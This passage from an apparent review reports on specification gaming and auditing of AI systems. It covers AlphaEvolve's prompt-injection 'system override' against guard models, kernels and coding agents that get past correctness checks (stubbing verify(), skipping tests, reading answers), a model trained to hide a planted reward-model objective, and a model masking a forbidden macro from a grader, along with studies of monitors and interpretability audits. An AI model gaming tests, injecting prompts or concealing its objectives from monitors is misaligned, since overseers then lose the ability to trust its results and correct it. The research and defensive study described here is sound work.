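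The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. One guard always lies, one always tells the truth, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind the first door. The prizes are $0, $100 and $110, and the player may ask two yes-or-no questions. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found questions that would win $110 every time if the guards followed their rules. But the strategy averaged only $83, because the language models playing the guards often misinterpreted the convoluted questions.

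Rewording the questions raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve's language model then proposed prompt injection, which means writing text that overrides another model's instructions, to "attack the framework of the simulation itself". One resulting question included the claim that a system override now required the guard to tell the truth. This trick earned the full $110, although the scorer had earlier marked down a correct solution.

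AlphaEvolve had written its plan in its reasoning and in code comments, so nobody needed an explanation method here. The written plan was also faithful, since it was carried out in the questions that followed. An optimiser that changes code at random leaves no such comments, but MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) describes similarly explicit reasoning in language models that game their tests.

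*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) also uses AlphaEvolve, and makes the mathematician responsible for designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

### Graphics-chip code that avoided its correctness check

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search. It wrote CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips, and Sakana said they could be 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard code in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. Outsiders tried to verify the speed-ups but could not. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user looked through some of the kernels and found that the system was exploiting how the evaluation code used memory. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100×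 Performance Gains* (2025), the company confirmed that this had allowed the system to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

A kernel that does nothing is extremely fast, and it can also pass the correctness check if the evaluation code runs the standard version first and leaves the correct answer in memory. The kernel may receive the same piece of memory for its own output, and the check then reads the correct answer there.

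Sakana's researchers later measured how much such exploits had inflated their results. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a newer version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the usual benchmark for this work. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but only 1.49 without the tasks that had loopholes. Some kernels had fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and a few of those can badly distort an average. If 99 kernels are 1.5 times as fast as the standard code and one appears to be 100 times as fast, the average is about 2.5.

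Some tasks were easy to cheat on because the correct outputs were very small. If every correct output is about 0.000001 and the check allows an error of 0.00001, a kernel can pass by always returning zero. KernelBench also tested each kernel on only one input shape. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) restates the intended requirement as a formal contract. The test has to include shapes that the optimiser was not given, and a kernel has to work for every input shape it is declared to handle, so one that works only for the benchmark's shape would break the contract.

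Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* also lists common exploits, the first of which is to call PyTorch's existing operations instead of writing new code. It then explains how to check whether a claimed speed-up is plausible. For instance, one can calculate how long the chip needs just to read the inputs from memory, since no kernel that uses all of them can run faster than that. Like Feldt's suspicion of his perfect scores, this check requires no understanding of the solution.

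### When code is short enough to read

Code, like the Pong agent's decision tree, is the solution itself. Someone who reads GenProg's repaired sorting program will see that it always returns an empty list, without having to guess which test would reveal this. It may still be hard to see why bad code scores well, because that often depends on the evaluator. The memory exploit, for example, makes sense only to someone who knows what the evaluation code leaves in memory.

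Length is the other difficulty. According to Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, evolved functions of up to 10 or 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve evolves files of up to hundreds of lines. AlphaEvolve also often runs in a "search mode", in which each program is a method for improving the best construction found so far. The final result may come from a chain of such programs, which the researchers say are not easy to interpret.

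The researchers could still study the constructions themselves, one of which inspired a separate mathematical paper. But constructions can also be unreadable: one of AlphaEvolve's best results was a step function with 50,000 parts, so irregular that the researchers found it difficult to plot. To get programs that people could understand, they asked for one that worked for every problem size and showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small sizes. This seemed to encourage simpler and more general ideas.

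There can also be too many solutions to read. Sakana's public archive contains about 30,000 kernels. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own kernels with the archive's on 59 problems. For each problem, it takes the archive's fastest kernel that had passed as correct and has a detector judge it without running it. If the detector classifies the kernel as gaming the benchmark or merely calling PyTorch, it moves on to the next fastest. This limits the reading to the few kernels most likely to matter, though its value depends on the detector.

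Lange and colleagues used language models to read new kernels before testing them on a chip. Separate checkers for compilation errors, memory errors and wrong numerical results were 82%, 80% and 73% accurate on sets of 30 kernels, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had tuned the checkers' instructions on those same sets, but the accuracy held up on about 20 new kernels. None of the checkers looked specifically for gaming.

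### Asking why a plan is best

A timetable or a delivery plan may have no code worth reading. The solution is a list of decisions, and the reasons for them are in the objective and the constraints. Several methods can link the decisions to those reasons.

A delivery planner has four customers. Serving three of them costs 10, 15 and 25, and serving the fourth, who lives far away, costs 70. The planner pays a penalty of 50 for each missed delivery. If sᵢ is 1 when the plan serves customer i and 0 when it doesn't, and cᵢ is the cost of serving that customer, the total to minimise is

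total = Σ cᵢsᵢ + 50 Σ (1 − sᵢ)

The best plan serves the three nearby customers and drops the remote one, for a total of 10 + 15 + 25 + 50 = 100.

In a contrastive question, a person asks why the optimiser didn't choose a particular alternative. Sensitivity analysis means changing one decision or number at a time and recording the effect on the total. A surrogate is a simple model, often linear, fitted to the many plans the optimiser tried on its way to the best one. A person can also compare good plans from many days and look for a rule they share.

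| Method | Result for the delivery plan |
|---|---|
| Contrastive question: why not serve the remote customer? | It would cost 20 more |
| Sensitivity to each decision | Reversing it adds 40, 35 or 25 for a nearby customer and 20 for the remote one |
| Surrogate fitted to the plans tried | Serving a nearby customer lowers the total by 40, 35 or 25, and serving the remote one raises it by 20 |
| Rule shared by good plans | Never serve a customer who costs more than 50 |

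The answer "20 more" reveals the penalty for dropping the remote customer. Serving them costs 70, so if that adds only 20 to the total, dropping them must already cost 50. The planner can then judge whether 50 is right, which none of the four methods can do. If 50 is the refund the company pays and nobody minds waiting, dropping the customer may be sensible, but if the parcel contains medicine, the penalty is far too low.

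Sensitivity analysis can also test the penalty. Raising it from 50 to 60 increases the total by 10 but doesn't change the plan, because dropping the customer still gives a lower total than serving them. The plan changes only when the penalty exceeds 70. Someone who tried only small changes would conclude that the penalty hardly mattered to the plan.

The surrogate is exact here because the costs are additive. On real routes they aren't, because a van that has already driven to a remote village can serve a second customer there at little extra cost. Suppose the penalty for not serving a customer is 50, and serving one customer in the village costs 70 but serving both costs 80. Serving either one alone would add 20 to the total, but serving both would save 20 by avoiding two penalties. If a fast but imperfect optimiser missed this, a contrastive question about one customer wouldn't reveal it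 either.

In *A Framework for Data-driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization*, Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues (2023) point out that contrastive questions assume the person already has an alternative in mind. Thinking of one is easy with four customers but not with 4,000. The shared rule helps more with 4,000, because someone who has never heard of the remote customer can still learn the threshold of 50 from it.

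Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2023) reverse the contrastive question in *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization*. They ask in which circumstances an alternative plan would have been better than the chosen one, and look for the smallest change that makes it so:

minimise distance(x′, x) subject to cost(alternative in x′) ≤ cost(chosen plan in x′)

Here x is the current situation, such as the time of day and the weather, and x′ is the changed one. In their example, an optimiser picks a route across downtown Los Angeles, but a delivery company normally takes a different one. The company's route would be best if the time were morning instead of midday. A dispatcher can check whether that makes sense.

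Forel and colleagues prove that no such change exists if the alternative was more expensive in every past observation. If serving the remote customer has always cost more than 50, no weather or time of day in the records will make it worthwhile. Learning this might make a planner look at the penalty, because the objective permanently rules the customer out.

All these methods rely on the same scorer as the optimiser. If someone had used Feldt's simulator to find out why the aircraft should not brake more gently, the answer would have been that gentle braking put more stress on the aircraft. An engineer would probably have recognised this as absurd, and a sensitivity analysis might have shown the stress dropping suddenly to zero as the force increased. But if an error in the scorer produces a plausible answer, the explanation will be plausible too.

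Aigner and colleagues suggest making explainability part of the objective. Their method trades some of the original objective for a solution that resembles accepted ones from similar past situations, which a manager can cite as the reason for it. On road networks, this made routes only slightly worse on the original objective. If planners had always served the remote customer, the method might well put that customer back into the plan. The plan would be better, but nobody would learn that the penalty was too low. The method would also count against an unusual solution that happened to be right, such as Hodjat's small set of rules.

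### Explanations that respect the constraints

A surrogate can describe a plan that isn't possible. *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (Otto, Kurtz and Birbil, 2025) gives a small example. The optimiser must maximise x₁ + x₂ while keeping 4x₁ + ax₂ at or below 10, where a is currently 4.1 and neither x₁ nor x₂ can be negative.

The best solution is x₁ = 2.5 and x₂ = 0, because x₁ uses slightly less of the limit per unit. If a fell below 4, the best solution would switch entirely to x₂. Otto and colleagues varied a slightly, solved the problem each time, and fitted a separate linear model to each quantity, x₁ ≈ 0.11a and x₂ ≈ 0.59a. At a = 4.1, these models predict about 0.45 and 2.42, which would use 11.7 when only 10 is available. They also make x₂ look more important than x₁, although the best solution doesn't use x₂.

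Their method, CLEMO, avoids much of this by fitting all the models together. It alters the problem's numbers slightly many times, solves each altered version, and chooses the simple models that minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ [ ‖g(θᵢ) − h(θᵢ)‖² + λ₁ (g_f(θᵢ) − f(g_x(θᵢ); θᵢ))² + λ₂ δ(g_x(θᵢ)) ]

Here θᵢ is one altered version of the problem, h is the solver's actual answer, and g is the prediction of the simple models. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second compares the predicted total, g_f, with the total f that the predicted plan, g_x, would really have. In the third, δ is the amount by which the predicted plan breaks the constraints. The weight wᵢ is larger for versions closer to the original problem, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much coherence matters compared with accuracy. CLEMO penalises incoherence rather than forbidding it, since there may be no simple model that satisfies every constraint.

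For the delivery plan, separate models might predict that the van serves all four customers at a total cost of 100, although that plan costs 120. CLEMO would penalise this mismatch. This makes the explanation more faithful to the problem as written, including the penalty of 50, but can't make it more faithful to what the planner wanted.

### Whether explanations find flawed objectives

None of the evaluations of these methods shows whether a planner with an explanation is more likely to find a wrong penalty than one without. Otto and colleagues tested CLEMO for accuracy, interpretability, coherence and stability under repeated sampling. Forel and colleagues report that their method finds explanations in a reasonable time with up to 500 features and 5,000 data points. Aigner and colleagues measured the extra cost of an explainable route.

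It is therefore plausible that explanations can expose an error in an optimiser's problem definition, as Zhou and colleagues claim, but the evidence comes mostly from people who watched solutions, read code or distrusted a score. Aigner and colleagues suggest that formal explanation methods have had so little attention partly because optimisation experts tend to regard their models as transparent already, since anyone can read the objective. A penalty in a four-customer problem is easy to read, but in a model with thousands of numbers, an explanation could at least show which of them determined the plan.

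A controlled test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give all planners the same set of plans, half of them produced from an objective with a deliberate mistake in it, and show explanations to only some of the planners. They could then count how many planners find the mistakes and how many report mistakes that aren't there.

Attacking a scorer directly has produced clearer numbers. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave frontier language models only the task descriptions from five benchmarks for AI agents and had them try to pass the tasks without doing the work. The models succeeded on 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16%. The true number of exploitable tasks may be higher, because a failed attack doesn't prove that a task is safe. Such attacks can find a loophole before any optimiser has used it, but they wouldn't help with the delivery planner, whose optimiser did exactly what the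 objective specified.

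## A language model audited for a hidden objective

Researchers have tested whether people can find a fault planted in a language model, but explanations of plans have not yet been tested this way. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes the test, an "auditing game" that Anthropic reported in 2025. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the fault.

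The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it had learned that reward models favour, even where users would not want it. Reward models score a language model's responses during training. This model would exploit any reward-model fault that its training text had described, rather than just one fault in one reward model, such as a preference for padded answers. Marks and colleagues use "objective" to mean only that the model's behaviour is consistent with pursuing something across many settings, including some that were not in its training.

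### Instilling the objective

The researchers first invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as preferring recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. A language model then wrote documents in the style of paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs that treated the biases as real and attributed their discovery to a fictional University of Oxford study. After further training on these documents, the audited model could describe the biases but exploited them no more than before.

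Next, the researchers trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 biases, first with example responses and then by reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had those 47 biases. They held back the other five, because a model that had merely picked up 47 habits would have no reason to show them. For each bias they measured

exploitation rate = responses that apply the bias / responses where it could apply

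If 40 responses contain a recipe and 10 of those recipes include chocolate, the rate is 25%. During this training, the rate rose for the held-out biases as well as the trained ones.

In a second test, the model read several news articles, one of which described a newly discovered bias, such as a preference for needless blocks of code. It then answered a question about a different article. The model adopted the new bias more often when the article attributed the bias to reward models than when it attributed it to another group, such as mathematicians, so it was not just following any suggestion it read. The same training without the invented documents produced much less of this behaviour.

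An early version of the model sometimes admitted to the objective when asked, so the researchers included a bias against acknowledging such flaws. They also added prompts to the reinforcement learning that were designed to extract the secret, so that the model would learn to resist them.

### What the four teams found

Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, including 4.5 million sequences of general text. One in 10,000 of those sequences came from the invented documents. Two of these teams could use sparse autoencoders, but the researchers asked the third not to. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send prompts and read the answers.

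The teams were to spend about a day looking for concerning behaviour. The researchers would then point out one odd behaviour, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and ask what caused it and what other behaviours had the same cause. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behaviour to known biases of reward models and identify more than 90% of the biases.

| Team | Access | Evidence that led to the objective | Working hours to discovery | Researcher-hours |
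|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weights, data, sparse autoencoders | an internal feature active on a sentence about concerning AI behaviour | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | weights, data, sparse autoencoders | odd responses, then the features active on them | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | weights, data | secrets that the model revealed when completing a sentence, then a search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | prompts and answers only | none (failed) | over 14 | over 70 |

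Team 1's time of 1.5 hours is less impressive than it looks, because Team 1 was the quickest member of a larger group, picked out after the fact. The researchers had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders, but one member in New York found the invented documents before most of the Californian members were awake, and the researchers then made that person a separate team.

The rest of team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its strange habits, such as adding a film recommendation to an unrelated answer. They found a feature that was active at these abrupt changes of subject and looked at similar features. Eventually they listed the habits in one prompt, and the eighth most active feature on that prompt was about biases in reward models.

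Team 3 started the model's answer with words written like a private note, "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention", and collected hundreds of completions. Some mentioned reward models and the Oxford study. Before searching the data for those terms, the team searched for two people's names from a training example. One, Carlos Mendoza, also appeared in an invented document, probably because language models often generate the same fictional names. This coincidence saved the team little time, since their next searches would have found the documents anyway.

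Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found the cause. They saw that the model rated its own sycophancy, the tendency to say what others want to hear, at 8.5 out of 10 on average. But they couldn't rule out that someone had trained each habit directly. The other teams could check this in the training data. Prompts alone could in principle have solved the game, because the model would list all 52 biases to anyone who asked about the Oxford study by name.

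### From an odd response to a feature

A language model's activity at one point in a text is a long list of numbers, which a sparse autoencoder rewrites as a few active features. In its standard form, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, the autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

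ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here h is the model's activity, z lists how active each feature is, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The function σ typically sets negative values to zero. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction in the model's internal space, and there are more features than numbers in h. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

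The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises total feature activity, which in practice leaves only a few features active at a time. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose the activity is (1.2, 1.6) and three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can reconstruct the activity exactly with values of 1.2 and 1.6, which sum to 2.8. The third can do it alone with a value of 2. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.28 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so training favours the single feature. Developers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every value of z and lengthening the directions to compensate.

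An auditor can use the features like this:

1. Run the model on a suspicious response, or on a sentence that describes the suspicion, and record its activity at each word.
2. Encode the activity and rank the features by how active they are over the whole text.
3. For each of the top features, read the training examples that activate it most.
4. Guess from those examples what the feature represents and why the model might have produced the response.
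5. Test the guess, for instance by raising or lowering the feature and seeing whether the response changes.

In one of the game's examples, the model answered a question about wedding rings and added that gold has atomic number 79. A feature that responded most strongly to documents about reward-model biases ranked 18th out of about a million on this answer. An auditor reading down the list would soon reach those documents, which describe reward models' supposed tendency to reward such details.

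Team 1 ranked the features only at the full stop of the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." and went through almost 200 before finding the right one. Ranking them at the last word, "behaviors", would have been much quicker.

### What the features added to a search of the data

After the game, Marks and colleagues used team 1's sentence as a search query. A small separate language model compared the sentence with each training document by meaning, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. This search never used the audited model, so it can't have revealed anything hidden in that model. Team 1's feature may likewise have responded only because the sentence and the documents were both about AI behaviour.

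Searching by meaning also often worked when the query described a bias, such as "recommending popular movies". It usually failed when the query was an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unexpected chocolate in it, because the recipe doesn't resemble a document about reward models. The features did connect such examples to the documents. An odd response wasn't even needed, because two of the 83 features that were almost always active on the marker that opens the model's turn were about reward-model biases.

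That is the best evidence that sparse autoencoders added something in this case. But the researchers who ran these comparisons already knew the answer, and they thought of inspecting the marker only after seeing a relevant feature there.

The sparse autoencoder's features also depended on its training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which AI agents audited a model with this objective. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. An outside auditor without the model's training data would probably have only the second kind.

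### Putting internal activity into words

A sparse autoencoder leaves someone to work out what each feature means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also at Anthropic, developed natural language autoencoders, which produce a written description directly. They use two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns the activity h into a text t. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to recover the activity. Training minimises the average error:

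loss = E‖h − R(t)‖²

Here R(t) is the reconstructor's attempt. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller error. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − loss / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activity. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the fraction explained is 0.7.

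The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true, and in some early runs the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries of ordinary text, then added a penalty for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. The autoencoders explained 30–40% of the variance after the first stage and 60–80% by the end of training.

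The two models could also have developed a private code hidden in normal-looking sentences. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

Researchers can also test a description by editing it, because the reconstructor turns the edited text back into activity. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its activity mentioned it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, reconstructed the activity from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's own activity. This produced more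 odd answers than a random change did. The result is good evidence that the description identified something the model used, though the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes replied to an English prompt in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt, and the model still replied in Russian when "champagne" replaced "vodka". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, which had taught the model to guess a user's native language from slight cues. They searched the training data and found such examples. Retraining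 without them would be a stronger test, but the descriptions had led to a specific, correct prediction about the data.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. A second method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, supported this account. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the misreported answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. That seems reasonable, although a more suspicious reader could take the same words as evidence of planned deception.

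They also checked for signs that the model recognised it was being tested, since a model that recognises a test may behave better there than in use. They sampled 50 points in each response and flagged the response if a description at any of those points referred to a test. More than 5% of responses were flagged in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model had never mentioned a test. By comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate of flagged responses. This rate is useful for comparing evaluations, but it doesn't measure how confident the model is that it is being tested.

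The clearest example of specification gaming came from the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions for one task prohibited macros, but the model used one and set a variable in its code to indicate that it hadn't. The descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, while the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

### Invented detail in the descriptions

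The descriptions often include false statements about the text the model was processing. For a passage about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. The descriptions got general themes right more often than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this difference was too noisy to show whether any single statement was true.

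Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured accuracy only for claims about the input, which an auditor can check by reading it. A claim that the model is trying to mislead a grader can't be checked this way. The verbaliser is itself a full language model, so it could infer a likely motive from the situation even if the activity didn't contain one. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and then testing the resulting idea by another method, as they did with the language switching.

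Explanation methods can also take shortcuts. Barez and colleagues report that existing tools for describing a model's internal activity in words often reconstruct the original input and produce a guess from it, and that standard benchmarks for these tools can be solved without access to the internal activity.

### The auditing game with AI agents

For their benchmark, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model with the same hidden objective. This time Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited the model, using different combinations of tools. An audit succeeded if its report established that the model's odd habits exploited known biases of reward models. The researchers trained both the natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder only on general text, without the invented documents.

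The value of the descriptions depended on the data available:

- With no training data to search, agents could find the cause using the descriptions. The sparse autoencoder did not help, because it had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself.
- With only the general text that contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the descriptions added nothing.
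- With all the training data, the descriptions improved the success rate. Agents without them tended to search the later stages of training, where they expected the problem to be, and did worse than agents that had only the general text.

The first result matters most for outside auditors because it comes from the situation in which team 4 failed. But these agents had access to the model's weights, which the method needs and team 4 lacked. The autoencoder also started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained what the model had learned from the documents.

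The researchers also used earlier work to choose where to look. They read the activity just before the model's midpoint, where that work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from an autoencoder two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and trying several takes a lot of compute. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the autoencoder's reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

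### Rebuilding the reward behind a model

A different approach starts from a model's responses. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to reconstruct the reward that shaped a model by comparing its responses with those of the same model before it was trained on human preferences. If training made a response more likely, the reward for it was presumably high. For a response y to a prompt x,

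R(x, y) = log(p_after(y | x) / p_before(y | x)) + a constant for that prompt

If training made a long answer eight times as likely and halved the probability of a short one, their rewards differ by log 16, or about 2.8.

In practice, the researchers train a network to score responses. For each prompt it sees one response from the trained model and four from the earlier one, and has to pick out the first. It assigns response i the probability

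Pᵢ = exp(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)

If the trained model's response scores 2 and the others score 0, its probability is about 65%. Training pushes this probability up.

A sparse autoencoder then splits the scoring network's activity into features. Because the last step of that network is linear, the reward splits in the same way:

R ≈ Σᵢ ωᵢfᵢ + c

Here fᵢ is the activity of feature i, ωᵢ is its fixed weight, and c is a constant. The method flags a feature if its contribution to the reward on known examples of reward hacking is more than two standard deviations above its normal contribution. For example, if a feature normally adds 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.9 on the hacked examples, the method flags it because it is three standard deviations above normal.

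Beigi and colleagues compared the reconstructed reward with the real one for five reward models. The rank correlations were between 0.81 and 0.89. Their introduction gives 0.89 or more in every case, which doesn't match their results. For a model that wrote overlong answers, the method flagged 22 features, which another language model labelled as wordiness, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For an overcautious model, it flagged 19, including stock refusals and hedging.

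The share of the reward that came from the flagged features separated hacked from normal responses with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 on three kinds of hacking, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the reward model's own score. On the overlong answers, length alone had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.88 for the features' share.

Further training that penalised the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly. This intervention tests the features as a group, and its result is more convincing evidence than their labels.

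IR³ needs about 100 to 500 examples of the hacking, so someone must already have noticed the problem. The labels about wordiness are also unsurprising, because the labelled passages come from answers chosen for being too long. In this respect, IR³ is closer to testing for a known tag than to discovering an unknown one.

It would probably not have solved the auditing game either, because a reward with separate points for chocolate, atomic numbers and 50 other things would explain the model's responses about as well as a single objective of pleasing reward models. The two would lead the model to act differently when it encountered a 53rd bias.

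### How far results from planted flaws carry over

The game was easier than a real audit in several ways. The invented documents stated the biases outright, whereas a real objective may emerge from many examples, none of which mentions it. The teams also knew to look for something concerning. None of them audited a sound model, so the game doesn't measure how often auditors would report a hidden objective that doesn't exist. The study in which 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers did include sound models, and some explanations lowered the ratings of those too.

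In one way the game was harder than many real audits, because the researchers had deliberately trained the model to keep its secret.

Planted flaws may also leave unusually clear traces. Barez and colleagues describe a model with a planted backdoor. The model behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. A simple linear probe detected the harmful mode with an AUC above 0.99, although the examples used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The model's internal activity differed so much between the two modes that many other probes would also have separated them.

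The evidence for these tools is weaker on less artificial tasks. The review cites a 2026 study in which AI agents had to predict how a model would behave in altered situations. Agents with tools that read the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read transcripts. The study tested tools other than natural language autoencoders, and its agents had to predict behaviour rather than find a hidden cause, so the two results don't directly conflict. But Barez and colleagues regard getting a clear benefit from such tools as an open problem.

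Feature names are another weak point. According to the review, two sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features. A feature can also fail to activate on inputs that fit its name. For example, one that seems to detect words starting with "s" may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature activates instead, and an auditor who relied on the name would miss such cases.

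A sensible name doesn't establish what a feature does. Marks and colleagues found that for some of the biases, strengthening a feature about reward-model bias made the biased response less likely, and they could not explain why. Barez and colleagues suggest three checks before relying on a feature: whether removing it removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether it affects anything else.

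These checks apply only to features that an auditor has found, so they can't establish that a model has no hidden objective. The review warns against drawing that conclusion from an analysis of only part of a model, and recommends stating exactly what the auditors examined. For example, Team 4 could have truthfully reported that more than 70 hours of prompting revealed no hidden objective, even though the model had one.

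## Coding models that pass tests without solving the task

Anthropic's researchers deliberately planted the fault that the four auditing teams looked for, but coding agents often learn to cheat without anyone intending it. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. In 2025, OpenAI was training one to make all the tests pass in small code repositories. In one task, the agent wrote in its chain of thought that the tests checked only a certain function and that a genuine solution would be hard. It then made a function called "verify" always return true, so the tests passed even though the function no longer verified anything.

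Baker, Huizinga and colleagues describe this case and several others in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. The agent wrote placeholder functions where test coverage was poor, altered libraries the tests relied on, and read the expected answers out of the test files. These are all specification gaming, with the test suite as the specification. GenProg did much the same when its sorting program returned an empty list, but people can examine a language model in more ways than they could examine GenProg. The model writes out reasoning before it acts, researchers with its weights can read its internal activity, and anyone who can run it can change its situation and see whether it still cheats.

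The behaviour was still widespread in late 2026. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested frontier models on hard programming problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still looked for it, mostly on the hardest problems. Models searched the project's history for the official fix, inspected the version-control system's stored data, and searched the file system for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code. Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak the answer. That is plausible, although human programmers also look for an existing fix before writing their own.

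Cheating rates vary between models and can change with each release. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Figures from earlier studies therefore apply to the models tested, and newer models have replaced most of those.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

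Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor the agent for cheating during training. The agent was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time and was much better at programming than GPT-4o. One version of the monitor received only the agent's actions and final output, and another also received its chain of thought.

To score the monitors, the researchers needed cases where they knew the agent had cheated. Two hacks had spread to nearly every training environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other triggered an error that made the testing software skip tests. Once the researchers knew about these hacks, they could find both with a simple text search.

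| Monitor | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both hacks together | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Out of 1,000 runs with one of these hacks, the first monitor would miss 400 and the second 50. The second monitor has slightly lower precision, which is the share of flagged runs that contained one of the two hacks. But both monitors were meant to flag any kind of cheating, and this measure counts a correct alarm about any other hack as a mistake. At 77% precision, the second monitor's 950 alarms about these two hacks would come with about 280 others, some of which were probably about real hacks.

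The 95% applies only to hacks that people already knew about. Baker and colleagues say they found few hacks that the monitor had missed in programming tasks, but describe this as anecdotal. The monitor detected the skipped tests before the researchers did, and the early exits at about the same time as they did.

In a second experiment, the researchers let a weaker agent edit the tests, although they had instructed it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the agent's edited tests but failed the original ones. This intervention test detects cheating without using any explanation. A GPT-4o monitor given only the agent's chain of thought eventually caught nearly all of these cases, because the agent wrote about its hacks more openly as training went on.

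There is a reason to expect such openness. A language model chooses each step partly on the basis of the text it has already written. If it has just written that a task seems hard and that it might skip some tests, then

p(hack | reasoning) > p(genuine fix | reasoning)

Training reinforces reasoning that leads to reward, so when a hack earns reward, training also reinforces the sentences in the chain of thought that made the hack more likely. Unlike a heatmap, which is computed after the decision, the chain of thought is part of how the agent reaches the decision, although it may not contain everything that mattered.

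Training an agent against such a monitor can make its reasoning less informative while it continues to cheat. Monitoring may also become harder for other reasons. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When the reasoning leaves out the reason

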